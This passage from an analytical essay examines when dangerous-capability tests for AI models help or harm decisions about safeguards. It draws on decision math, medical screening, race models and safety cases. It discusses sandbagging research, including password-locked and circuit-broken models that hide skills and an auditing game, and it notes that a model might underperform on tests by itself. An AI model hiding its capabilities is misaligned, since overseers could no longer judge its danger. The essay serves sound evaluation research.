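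In the group with catheters, 68% of patients died in hospital, compared with 66% of the others. After adjustment, the risk of death was 1.09 times as high with a catheter, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.27. The interval is consistent with a small benefit, no effect or a moderate harm. Unlike the test in the worked example, the catheter also did some harm itself, because inserting it caused complications in 46 of 486 patients, none of them fatal. The trial shows that a measurement can be accurate and widely trusted without saving lives on average, but it can't show whether doctors misread the numbers or read them correctly and had no better treatment to offer.

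In an AI equivalent, researchers would randomly choose which models to test, let institutions respond as they normally do, and compare the harm and the cost of safeguards in the two groups. The main obstacle is the number of models needed. With the figures in the worked example, and safeguards as the default, researchers would need about 440 tested models to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss of 0.46. With release as the default, they would need about 750 models in each group to detect the gain of 0.54. Developers release far fewer frontier models than that in a year. The harms are also rare and hard to trace to one model, and few people would accept leaving a possibly dangerous model untested for an experiment. Doctors at first had a similar objection to going without the catheter, and an earlier Canadian trial failed because many of them thought it unethical.

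Randomising the readers would be more practical. Researchers could collect files on older models whose abilities are now well understood, and give each file to officials and company managers with or without the original test result. Each participant would say whether the model should have strong safeguards. The answers given without a result would estimate $q_D$ and $q_H$, and those given with one would show how far people trust a pass. A hundred independent decisions would estimate each proportion to within about 10 percentage points. However, the participants would know that nothing was at stake, and commercial pressure may influence the real default more than anything in the files.

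An institution could also write down its decision before it opens a test report. This takes almost no effort and records real decisions made under real pressure. But people who know a result is coming may not think hard about the first decision, or may choose a careless default because they expect the test to catch any mistake. The recorded decision may then differ from the one they would have made if there had been no test.

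## When developers and competitors react to the test

The worked example has so far assumed that 20% of models are dangerous whether or not anyone tests them. Good's theorem depends on a similar assumption, that gathering information changes nothing else. But developers know that a test is coming, and competitors read the published results. If either group changes its behavior in response, a test can do harm even when everyone interprets the results correctly.

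### When others know that you know

Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes a game, devised by the economist Martin Osborne, in which free information hurts the player who gets it. The world is in one of two equally likely states. Player 1 chooses Top or Bottom, and Player 2 chooses Left, Middle or Right at the same time. With the example's one adjustable number set to 0.2, the payoffs in the first state are as follows, with Player 1's first.

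| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0.4 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.6 |
| Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

In the second state, the Middle and Right columns change places.

If neither player knows the state, Left is Player 2's best choice whatever Player 1 does. Against Bottom, for example, Left gives her 2, while Middle and Right each give her 1.5 on average. Player 1 can work this out, so he chooses Bottom and they both get 2.

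Now suppose Player 2 learns the state and Player 1 knows that she has. She will choose Right in the first state and Middle in the second, since each gives her more than Left in that state. Bottom would then give Player 1 nothing, so he switches to Top, where he gets 1 and she gets only 0.6.

Player 2 is still free to ignore what she has learned, which is all that Good's proof requires. If Player 1 believed that she would ignore it, they could both still get 2. But he knows that she would do better by using it if he chose Bottom. The information hurts her only because he knows she has it. If she had learned the state in secret, he would have chosen Bottom and she would have got 3.

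A capability test could have a similar effect if the developer keeps the result to itself. Two developers might be willing to delay their next models while neither knows how capable its own model is. If one tests its model before they sign an agreement, the other may refuse to sign, suspecting that the first will keep to the agreement only if its result was disappointing. Publishing the result would remove this suspicion, but it can prevent agreements in another way.

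### Agreements that publication can prevent

In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that public information can leave everyone worse off by preventing people from sharing risk. For example, two farmers might each have a crop worth 100 and know that a storm will ruin one of the two. Neither knows which, and both dislike risk, so they plan to sign a contract to split whatever survives, which would guarantee each of them 50. If a forecaster announces whose crop will survive, and they haven't signed yet, the lucky farmer will refuse to sign. Before the announcement, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 100 or nothing instead of a certain 50. The forecast makes both worse off in this sense even though it is free and accurate, but it would do no harm if it came after they signed.

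AI policy researchers have proposed a similar arrangement, the windfall clause, in which developers promise in advance to share any profits above a very high threshold. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies the idea in a model where companies cut corners on safety to win a race. A developer presumably has most reason to sign while it doesn't know who will win, so publishing a result that showed one company far ahead could discourage that company, whose signature matters most, from signing. *The IAEA Solution* considers a different pact, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of leading are high, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap between the rivals, so revealing the gap could either help or hurt.

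I doubt dangerous capability tests in particular do much harm this way. Rivals can already learn a lot about who is ahead from released products and ordinary benchmarks. And unlike the farmers, who can't do anything to save the crop, people who read that a model can break into networks can fix their software or add safeguards.

### What rivals learn about the race

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing for a dangerous technology. Each state decides how much to invest in safety, and each unit of safety lowers its performance by one unit. The better performer is more likely to win, but using the technology may cause a disaster that hurts both states equally. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a state minds its rival winning, and decisiveness, which is how much a small lead in performance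 improves the chance of winning.

In a comparison of disaster risk under three levels of knowledge, risk is never higher when states don't know even their own capabilities than when each knows only its own. Learning that it is weak gives a state a reason to risk cutting corners, whereas a state that doesn't know its own strength can't tell whether doing so would help.

When both capabilities are made public, states compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but cut safety drastically if they turn out to be close. If the slightest lead decides the race, the chance that the winner avoids disaster is the gap in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, the chance of disaster is zero for a gap of 0.9 or more, 50% for a gap of 0.45, and 90% for a gap of 0.09. When a lead is less decisive, luck matters more and the reduction in competition outweighs the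 cuts to safety, so public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the dangerous case with Sputnik. The United States did not prioritise its satellite programme until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, then sped up and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

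In this model, a developer's private test of its own system never lowers the risk and can raise it, while publishing the result can help or harm. The main purpose of a dangerous capability test is to help people decide on safeguards, but nobody in the model uses a result that way. The model is therefore better evidence about the side effects of testing than about its overall value.

In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competed with an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A published ranking could push lagging companies the same way, though they have much more to lose than participants in an experiment.

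### Testing until a model passes

Developers can also react by choosing which results to report. Suppose a developer runs a test with a sensitivity of 0.6 five independent times and releases the model without safeguards if it passes any of them. A dangerous model fails all five with probability $0.6^5$, or 0.078, so it is released without safeguards 92% of the time. Of the 20 dangerous models in a hundred, about 18.4 do harm and 1.6 get safeguards. The loss is 1.86 per model, and the value of the test falls from 0.08 to −0.86.

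| Runs, with release on any pass | Value if $s=0.6$ | Value if $s=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| 2 | −0.35 | 0.46 |
| 5 | −0.86 | 0.06 |
| 6 | −0.92 | −0.04 |

The harm depends on the developer hiding the other runs. If the institution sees all five results, a single failure proves that the model is dangerous, because harmless models never fail. If it knows only that the developer had five tries, it should estimate a 0.187 probability that the model is dangerous after a reported pass, and keep the safeguards.

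The numbers are this bad only if the runs are also independent. Rerunning the test changes nothing if the same dangerous models pass every time, as with the three evaluators who shared a token cap. But luck does affect results on hard tasks. Claude Mythos Preview failed most of its attempts at The Last Ones, so someone who tried it once would probably have seen it fail.

More often, a developer changes the model between tests. A critic of Anthropic's report on the Claude 4 models suspected that the company tested many snapshots (versions saved during training), used the results to guide further training, and released a snapshot once it passed most of the tests. A developer that does this only releases models that pass, so a released model might have passed by luck when nearly identical snapshots would have failed.

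Training after a failure may also fix the problem, which rerunning the same test can't do. Suppose each round of training removes the danger from half of the dangerous models that fail, and the developer repeats the process until every model passes. With a sensitivity of 0.6, 57% of the dangerous models still reach the public unfixed. The loss is 1.14 per model even if the extra training costs nothing, so putting safeguards on every model would have been better. To improve on that, the training would have to work more than two thirds of the time.

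For dangerous capabilities, however, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes nearly the opposite of picking a passing result. Anthropic tested several snapshots of each model, including some without safety training, and gave decision-makers every score any snapshot achieved, to be conservative. If a failure on any of five independent tests counts against a model, sensitivity rises from 0.6 to 0.99 and the test is worth 0.78.

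The criticism fits Anthropic's tests of harmful behaviour better. Anthropic's experts shared their findings with the staff training the models to help them improve later versions. Early candidates for Claude Opus 4 readily helped to plan terrorist attacks when instructed to, and Anthropic considered this largely fixed after several rounds of changes. Staff who worked on the assessment replied to the critic that they had not trained the model against a fixed set of tests, and that once a test had guided training, they gave more weight to others. But they had not kept any test in reserve until the end.

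A developer has less reason to train a model to do badly on capability tests, since it usually wants to sell those capabilities. (A model that recognises a test could still underperform by itself.)

### Riskier models after a good test

Even an honest developer may take more risks because it trusts the test. This is called risk compensation. Sam Peltzman gave the best-known example in 1975, when he argued that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

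In the worked example, when the institution uses the test with a sensitivity of 0.9, each dangerous model causes an average loss of $0.9\times 1+0.1\times 10=1.9$ units. With 20% of models dangerous, the average loss across all models is 0.38, which is 0.62 less than the loss of 1 without the test. That gain disappears if reassured developers build enough riskier models to raise the dangerous share from 20% to $1/1.9$, or about 53%. With a sensitivity of 0.6, a rise to 22% is enough to cancel the test's benefit.

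Beyond 53%, the result depends on whether the institution notices the change. If it does, it stops trusting a pass and puts safeguards on every model, so the test is worth 0. If it still assumes that 20% of models are dangerous when the true figure is 70%, it loses 1.33 per model and the test is worth −0.33. (These figures leave out whatever the developer gains from building riskier models.)

*notes on risk compensation*, an essay with a simple mathematical model, works out how strong the effect could be. A developer chooses a level of capability, $C$, after others have done an amount $S$ of safety work. The probability of avoiding catastrophe is $e^{-C/S}$. The developer values the outcome at $C+k$ if there is no catastrophe and at 0 if there is, where $k$ is the value of life without the AI system. It therefore maximises

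$$e^{-C/S}(C+k)$$

The developer's best choice is $C=S-k$, or no AI if $S$ is less than $k$. If $k$ is 0, the chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work people do, because the developer uses all of the improvement to build more capable systems. If $k$ is 1, raising $S$ from 1 to 2 and then to 4 lowers the chance of survival from 100% to 61% and then to 47%.

The result is this extreme because more capability always brings more benefit. If we cap $C$ at 3, survival recovers to 69% when $S$ is 8 and to 90% when $S$ is 30. The essay compares this with aviation. If planes still crashed as often as the first prototypes did, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be fewer crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly.

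Compensation should thus be strongest when fear of an accident is holding people back a lot. A commenter on the essay doubted that this was true of AI developers, who seemed to be going nearly as fast as they could. In 2026, however, developers restricted Mythos Preview and delayed parts of Astra's development because of what the models could do, which weakens that objection. The comments also suggest that capability tests may differ from other safety work because they help people agree on how large the risks are. A developer that had underestimated the danger might take fewer risks after seeing a result.

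Competition can strengthen risk compensation. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, two rival states can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Making the technology safer reduces the risk of any given version, but it can tempt a state to use a more dangerous one. This can increase the total risk until the technology is fairly safe, after which every further improvement reduces it. That point comes sooner when the rivals are more hostile. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Trager, similarly finds that cheaper computing can make competing developers either safer or less safe, depending on whether additional computing improves safety or performance faster.

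A developer might also do less safety work because it expects someone else to find the problems. Economists call this crowding out. Safety rules can also backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that makes a general AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, weak rules that apply only to the second company can make the final product less safe, while stronger, well-placed rules can improve safety and benefit both companies.

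### The dangerous valley

A test can also do harm because the developer bears only part of the damage. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls a version of this the "dangerous valley problem". It assumes that a developer judges the risk reasonably well but cares mainly about its own interests. If a system is very unsafe, the developer withholds it to protect itself, and if it is very safe, releasing it benefits everyone. In between, releasing it benefits the developer but harms society. Safety work that moves a very unsafe system only into this middle range therefore makes things worse, because the developer then releases it.

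Their argument is informal and mostly about work that makes AI systems behave as intended, but they count safety evaluations as part of that work. The worked example shows how a test could have the same effect. Suppose the developer bears 6 of the 10 units of harm that a dangerous model does without safeguards, as well as the full cost of the safeguards. Without a test, it expects to lose 1.2 units by releasing a model without safeguards, so it pays 1 unit for them.

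The developer now runs the test with a sensitivity of 0.3 and puts the probability of danger after a pass at 0.149. Its expected loss from an unprotected release is then 0.89, so it drops the safeguards. The test is worth 0.10 to the developer and −0.46 to society, even though no one misread the result.

With this test, the problem arises only if the developer bears between 5 and about 6.7 units of the harm. If it bore less, it would have released the models unprotected anyway, and if it bore more, it would have kept the safeguards. Guest and colleagues recommend windfall clauses, better security for model weights, and licences that would let a regulator block releases too risky for society. They expect such measures can make safety work very beneficial overall.

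### Deterrence and early safeguards

Expecting a test can also make developers more careful. Suppose a developer gains $g$ if it gets a dangerous model past the test, and loses $d$ through delay, extra safeguards or damage to its reputation if the test catches the model. The risk isn't worth taking if

$$s\,d>(1-s)\,g$$

A test with a sensitivity of 0.9 deters a developer if the loss from getting caught is more than a ninth of the gain. With a sensitivity of 0.3, the loss has to be more than 2.3 times the gain, so a weak test can still deter a developer that would lose a lot by failing it.

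Deterrence can make a test worth having even when people trust it too much. If an institution acts on every pass from the test with a sensitivity of 0.3, each dangerous model causes an average loss of 7.3 units. If the prospect of the test reduces the dangerous share from 20% to below 14%, the average loss across all models falls below 1, and the test is worthwhile even though the institution still misreads its results.

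Developers may find it hard to avoid dangerous capabilities, though, because hacking skill tends to come with programming skill, which is one of the main things customers pay for. A more practical reaction is to have safeguards ready before a test result requires them. Anthropic had already used stronger safeguards on Opus 4 as a precaution, and it later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". In the worked example, a missed capability does no harm if the developer keeps such protections whatever the test finds.

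A larger penalty for failing also gives a dishonest developer more reason to rerun the test in secret. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a single run, a penalty of two thirds of the gain is enough to deter the developer. If the developer can hide up to four failures and report one pass, the penalty has to be nearly 12 times the gain.

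## Rules for using a weak test without being misled by it

An institution that loses 0.46 per model by trusting a weak test could stop running the test or learn to interpret its results correctly. Learning seems better, because a reader who knows that the test's sensitivity is 0.3 ignores a pass and loses nothing, and still gains 0.62 per model whenever a strong test becomes available.

### Mending the reader

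Doctors and their critics have had much the same argument about medical tests. *Preventing overdiagnosis* argues for less testing. Screening finds early cancers that would never have caused symptoms or death, and sensitive scans pick up abnormalities too small to matter, so healthy people get treatment they don't need. Critics reply that a doctor who had reason to think a patient was probably healthy before the scan can still take that into account afterwards, and can choose to operate only if the finding is serious enough to justify the risk.

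One answer to the critics is that doctors often can't tell a harmless lump from a dangerous one. But a finding that doesn't separate the two should barely change a doctor's mind, so this is really a complaint about how doctors read the scan. A better answer is that the doctor isn't a lone reasoner. A doctor who sees a lump and does nothing may face a lawsuit if it turns out to be cancer. In the same way, a manager who keeps costly safeguards on a model that has passed will have to explain this to colleagues who want to drop them. (In medicine the trouble mostly follows positive results, and in the worked example it follows passes.)

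The PSA blood test for prostate cancer finds many low-risk cancers, and treating them can leave men incontinent or impotent. In 2012 an American expert panel, the US Preventive Services Task Force, advised against screening any men with it. *Association of the USPSTF Grade D Recommendation Against Prostate-Specific Antigen Screening* cites studies that found fewer tests, biopsies and diagnoses in the following years, but also more cancers that had already spread when doctors found them.

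Meanwhile, more doctors were responding to positive results by monitoring low-risk cancers and holding off on treatment, an approach called active surveillance. Its use in low-risk men rose from 14.3% in 2009 to 40.4% in 2013, according to AAFP's *Personalize Decisions on PSA Screening for Men Ages 55-69*. In 2018 the task force (USPSTF) softened its advice, citing active surveillance and new evidence that screening prevents some deaths. *PSA Screening at 20 Years* (McCrear, 2026) describes a review which found that repeated screening from ages 55 to 69 prevents about 2 deaths from prostate cancer per 1,000 men invited over 20 years, though it still leads to overdiagnosis. The American Cancer Society now recommends a test every two years from age 50 for men at average risk, according to *Guideline recommends regular prostate cancer screening for men* (Leiser, 2026). Changing how doctors respond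 to a positive result seems to have made the same test more worthwhile.

South Korea's experience with thyroid cancer is harder to interpret. After a public debate about overdiagnosis, new diagnoses fell from 91.9 per 100,000 people in 2012 to 50.6 in 2015. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) found in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* that the death rate among diagnosed patients rose from 0.76 per 1,000 person-years for those diagnosed in 2013 to 2.70 for those diagnosed in 2018. They worry that doctors may be overlooking dangerous cases. But diagnosing fewer harmless cancers raises the death rate among diagnosed patients even if no more people die, and earlier studies found that thyroid cancer deaths in the whole population kept falling.

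Active surveillance changed what doctors did after a result, but changing how they read the result may be harder. *The Effect of Including Benchmark Prevalence Data of Common Imaging Findings* (Jarvik, Meier and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in which 98 American clinics started receiving spine scan reports with an added note, each from a randomly chosen date. The note gave the share of people of the same age, without back pain, who have the same findings. Among about 239,000 patients, it made no significant difference to the use of back care over the next year. The estimated change was a fall of 0.7% (95% confidence interval from a 2.9% fall to a 1.5% rise). Opioid prescriptions fell slightly, from 37.0% of patients to 36.2%.

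Stating in a report that "this test has a sensitivity of 0.3" is an easy way to try to correct how readers interpret a pass, but it would be unwise to rely on it. Proper training might do more. The other remedies mostly restrict what a pass can be used to justify.

### A rule that only adds safeguards

The simplest restriction is a one-way rule. If a test reveals a dangerous capability, the institution adds safeguards, and if the model passes, the institution does whatever it would have done without the test. Overrating the test can't hurt, because a pass never removes a safeguard.

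The usual objection to this rule is that it wastes good tests. If the default is safeguards on every model, the rule prevents the weak test's loss of 0.46 but also gives up the gain of 0.62 from a test with a sensitivity of 0.9. An institution that can't tell which of these two tests it has should prefer the rule if it thinks the chance of having the stronger one is below 43%.

The rule has much smaller downsides with other defaults. The middle row of this table uses the earlier panel of experts, who flag 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones.

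| Default without the test | One-way rule, $s=0.3$ | Trusting every pass, $s=0.3$ | One-way rule, $s=0.9$ | Trusting every pass, $s=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on every model | 0 | −0.46 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Safeguards where the experts flag danger | 0.11 | −0.74 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Release every model without safeguards | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

An institution that follows its experts loses only 0.02 by adopting the rule when the test is strong, and gains 0.85 when the test is weak. The loss is small because the experts have already cleared most of the harmless models, which leaves few that a pass could clear. An institution that would otherwise release everything loses nothing by adopting the rule.

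The middle row assumes that the experts are as careful as they would have been without the test. If a pass makes them less careful, they may still follow the rule, but their default decision is no longer the one they would have made without the test. With the weak test, the gain of 0.11 disappears if the share of dangerous models that they flag among those that pass falls from 80% to 71%. The panel should therefore record its view before it sees the result.

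The rule also has a political drawback, which the table leaves out. A company has more reason to resist adding safeguards if they can never be removed. An institution could soften the rule by removing safeguards on the basis of other evidence, or by counting a pass once someone has shown that the test works.

### Planting capabilities to measure sensitivity

To show that a test works, someone has to run it on models known to have the capability. Researchers can make such models by training them to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password. They can use the password to confirm that the skill is there, then count how often testers who don't know the password manage to bring the skill out.

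Small samples make this less conclusive. Suppose the testers find the capability in 18 of 20 models. The best estimate of $s$ is 0.9, but luck may have raised it. The one-sided 95% lower bound, which is the lowest sensitivity that would produce a result at least this good 5% of the time, is about 0.72. This is above the break-even sensitivity of 0.56, so a pass can count. If they find 6 of 8, the bound is only 0.40 and a pass can't count. Six out of six is just enough, with a bound of 0.61, but the bound for five out of five is slightly below break-even.

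More severe harms require larger samples. If a dangerous model does 50 units of harm, the testers need to find the capability in 36 models without a miss, and at 100 units they need 73.

Insisting on 95% confidence is stricter than necessary to minimise expected loss. If an institution began by thinking every value of $s$ equally likely, then after 6 finds out of 8 its average estimate would be 0.7. Its expected gain from acting on a pass would be 0.26 per model, which it would give up by following the strict rule. In return, the rule gives some protection in case planted capabilities are easier to find than natural ones. For example, after 18 finds out of 20, the lower bound stays above break-even as long as the test finds natural capabilities at least 77% as often as planted ones.

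In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover skills that models had been trained to hide, even when the demonstrations came from a narrower subject. Rewarding the models for good answers also often worked, though less reliably.

Other researchers then made the skill harder to reach with circuit breaking, which changes the model's internal processing as well as its answers when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction, testers could recover the skill with prompts alone from models with and without circuit breaking, for example by showing worked examples or writing the start of the model's answer. Steering the model's internal activity didn't work. On programming tasks, prompts failed on the circuit-broken model, and only further training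 recovered the skill.

If the same testers had used only prompts, they would have measured a high sensitivity on one kind of task and a very low one on the other. A measured $s$ applies only to tests that resemble the trial in both task and method. Work in this area still relies on the same two kinds of model. For example, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a password-locked model and a circuit-broken one.

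### Testers against a team that hides the skill

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports the most adversarial trial so far. One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability. The other three were harmless decoys with odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the models hiding ability by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one of the two that hid ability and accusing all three decoys. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

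This is less discouraging for capability tests, because they only have to bring out a skill, while the second team had to say whether a model was hiding something. Training on a single correct demonstration from the test itself restored full performance in every model that was hiding its ability. The same training sometimes improved the decoys too, which made it a poor way to tell which models were hiding something. That matters less for a capability test. If one demonstration makes a model able to do something dangerous, anyone who can train the model can make it dangerous, though a member of the public who can only send it prompts may not be able to.

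Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform for their own reasons. All their models that hid capabilities came from one base model, and they tested so few that they don't try to estimate detection rates. Twenty models trained in the same way to hide a capability likewise provide less evidence than twenty independent trials, because a method that elicits the capability from one will probably work on the rest. On the other hand, the team that made the models was trying to fool the testers, while most natural elicitation failures aren't caused by anyone deliberately.

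The larger problem is that a password locks away a skill the model has in full, while a token cap hides a skill by stopping the model before it finishes. A test could find every planted capability in a set of short tasks and still miss a model that needs 30 million tokens to break into a network. Evaluators could instead take older models that have already succeeded at a long attack with a large token budget, run the standard test on them, and count how many it catches. This would include failures caused by the cap. It would still leave out capabilities that nobody has yet elicited, which would worry Barnett and Thiergart, who point out that evaluators can't train a model on demonstrations of an attack no human has discovered.

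### Moving only part of the way

An institution that can't measure the sensitivity $s$ might try to correct for overconfidence by changing its beliefs less than a result seems to warrant. If it thinks $s$ is 0.9, a pass would lower its probability of danger from 0.2 to 0.024. Moving only half that distance leaves the probability at 0.112, which is above the threshold of 0.1, so the institution keeps the safeguards and avoids the loss.

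If the sensitivity is really 0.3, the institution still over-updates, though by less, because the correct posterior is 0.149 and it goes down to 0.112. The test can therefore still do worse than having no test, which it couldn't if the institution were under-updating. Suppose a dangerous model does 8 units of harm instead of 10, so that safeguards are worth having above a probability of 0.125. The institution now drops them after a pass, and the test is worth −0.18. To be safe whatever the stakes, it would have to move no more than 29% of the way, and it can't work out that figure without knowing $s$.

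Halving also treats every test alike. With 10 units of harm, it avoids the danger of a weak test but loses the benefit of a strong one. Moving two thirds of the way would keep the 0.62 from the strong test but also bring back the −0.46 from the weak one. It makes more sense to be cautious about the sensitivity itself. After 18 finds out of 20, an institution could use the lower bound of 0.72 for sensitivity, which puts the probability of danger after a pass at about 0.066 and gives the institution a reason to drop the safeguards.

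### Reports that show when a pass is empty

A good report can help readers tell a strong test from a weak one. Suppose half of an institution's tests have a sensitivity of 0.9 and half have a sensitivity of 0.3. If the institution trusts all of them, the tests are worth an average of 0.08 per model. If it can use the reports to identify the weak tests and ignore their passes, the average rises to 0.31.

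AISI recommends reporting a capability curve, which shows how a model's score changes as its token budget grows. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score is only a lower bound. If it has levelled off, a larger budget probably wouldn't have helped. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by finding the point at which a larger budget no longer lets a model complete harder tasks. Below that budget, a reader can't tell whether a model failed because it lacks the skill or because it had too few tokens.

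This rule would be demanding. All ten models that AISI examined on its narrow hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so none of them could have received a pass that counts. AISI is working on ways to predict the results of large runs from small ones, which would help. A flat curve also doesn't show whether different tools, prompts or further training would improve the results. A model with a badly designed set-up may level off early because it keeps making the same mistake.

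Some of a test's weaknesses have to be explained in words. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their tests and defend them before outside experts. They list three assumptions for an existing model: that the evaluators have thought of every relevant way to do harm, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real thing, and that the evaluators have brought out enough of the model's ability. Predicting what the next model can do takes further assumptions, for instance that warning signs will appear well before the dangerous skill does.

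They think evaluators should probably run tests even when nobody can justify these assumptions, but that developers shouldn't then use the results to argue that a model is safe. This matches the one-way rule with an exit. But they go further than that rule and say regulators could halt development if the justifications are inadequate. Since they believe nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions, at least for AI systems acting on their own, a strict regulator would halt a lot of development. The worked example doesn't include the losses from doing so.

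A list of assumptions could also have little effect, like the note on the spine scans. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes a similar point about documentation checklists and proposes requiring institutions to rely on a test only as far as the evidence supports. In practice, somebody needs the authority to void a pass.

### Margins, and models far from the line

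Another remedy is to lower the threshold so that a model fails the test before it becomes dangerous. In the earlier example, the danger line was a time horizon of 8 hours and the capped test showed a seventh of a model's true horizon. Lowering the test's threshold to about 70 minutes would correct for this.

With the lower threshold, harmless models will fail too, but the institution can tolerate many of these failures. If the lower threshold raises the sensitivity from 0.3 to 0.9 but flags a quarter of harmless models, the test has a value of 0.42. It stays worthwhile until it flags more than about three quarters of them.

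A margin works only if it is at least as wide as the shortfall, which changes over time. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a sevenfold margin that is wide enough this year may be too narrow next year. In their later paper, Barnett and Thiergart add that a better way of eliciting models' capabilities could bring out the warning signs and the dangerous skill at once, leaving no time to react.

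A rough test may be enough when a model is far from being dangerous. A 2024 proposal would let developers use easier tasks or weaker elicitation as long as they are running the full test properly by the time a model could be dangerous. If a model can't do a strictly easier version of a task, there is little point in testing it on the harder one. Suppose a model's measured time horizon is 5 minutes. Even if its true horizon is seven times that, or 35 minutes, it would have to double almost four times to reach 8 hours. If horizons double every three to five months, that would take roughly 11 to 19 months.

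In the worked example's terms, such a model has a low prior, so the institution would release it without safeguards anyway and a pass doesn't change the decision. Under the proposal, developers still have to use the basic elicitation techniques, because the gap between decent and excellent elicitation can be large and unpredictable. A developer whose model might be near the threshold must also have the full test ready or be prepared to pause. The leading models no longer qualify for this allowance on hacking, where OpenAI has already rated one of its own models Critical.

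### Arguing that a model can't do it

Engineers in other industries put arguments of this sort into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The simplest version for AI is an inability argument, sketched in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), that the system poses no unacceptable risk because it couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried.

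*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) breaks the claim that a model's hacking abilities pose no unacceptable risk into smaller claims, such as that it can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding flaws in critical infrastructure. It supports these with test scores. Each step in the argument also comes with a claim that the step is sound, including that the evaluators did not under-elicit the model's abilities. To support that claim for the most capable attackers, evaluators would keep improving prompts, tools and training until the model no longer fails for silly reasons and further effort brings little improvement. They would also hand over their records for independent review.

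The template also lists what could defeat each claim. Evaluators may choose tasks that the model is bad at, because their employer wants to release it. A state may train the model on its private collection of software flaws, which no evaluator could match. Goemans and colleagues suggest conservative thresholds to partly address the risk that attackers will elicit more capability from the model than the evaluators did.

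Writing all this down makes an uninformative pass easier to spot, but a long argument can also look stronger than it is, because small doubts about each claim add up. The claims in the template are either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues would like later versions to attach probabilities to them. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 0.9 if every supporting claim holds and detects nothing if any of them fails. With six independent claims, each 95% likely, the expected sensitivity is 0.66 and a pass can still count. With ten, it is 0.54, just below break-even.

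Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers were largely relying on inability arguments, often without saying so. Such arguments have become harder to make for the strongest models. OpenAI's decision on Astra and Anthropic's on Claude Sonnet 5.5 were based on safeguards and didn't require the model to pass a capability test.

### When to skip the test or withhold the verdict

Sometimes it is better not to test, most clearly when an institution puts safeguards on every model, its test is probably below the break-even sensitivity, and its leaders will act on a pass whatever the rules say. With a sensitivity of 0.3, a one-way rule that the leaders follow 80% of the time still leaves an average loss of 0.09 per model. If they follow it every time, the test does no harm, but it helps only if a failure would lead to something stronger than the usual safeguards. The money would be better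 spent on the safeguards, or on planted models to find out what the test can detect.

It may also be better to delay the test until the institution has agreed on what result would change its decision. Gekker and colleagues want people to argue about the threshold while they are designing the test, before they see the score. Without prior agreement, anyone who wants to release the model can cite a passing score as support.

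None of this applies to a developer that would otherwise release the model unprotected, which should run even a poor test.

Between these cases, an evaluator can run the test and publish the results without a verdict. The report could say that a model solved 3 of 40 tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens each and was still improving at that limit, without using the word "pass". Doctors have considered something similar for prostate cancer. *Low‐risk prostate lesions* reviews the evidence on whether to stop calling the mildest cases "cancer".

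Readers may infer a "pass" even if the evaluator never uses the word, just as researchers lost confidence at a p-value of 0.05 that nobody had labelled. They certainly will if the evaluator announces only failures, because silence then means a pass. To avoid this, the evaluator can report either that the test revealed the capability or that the result is inconclusive, and reserve "pass" for tests with a measured sensitivity high enough for the decision at hand. With the weak test, 6 of the hundred models would fail and the other 94 would be inconclusive, which gives nobody a reason to remove their safeguards.
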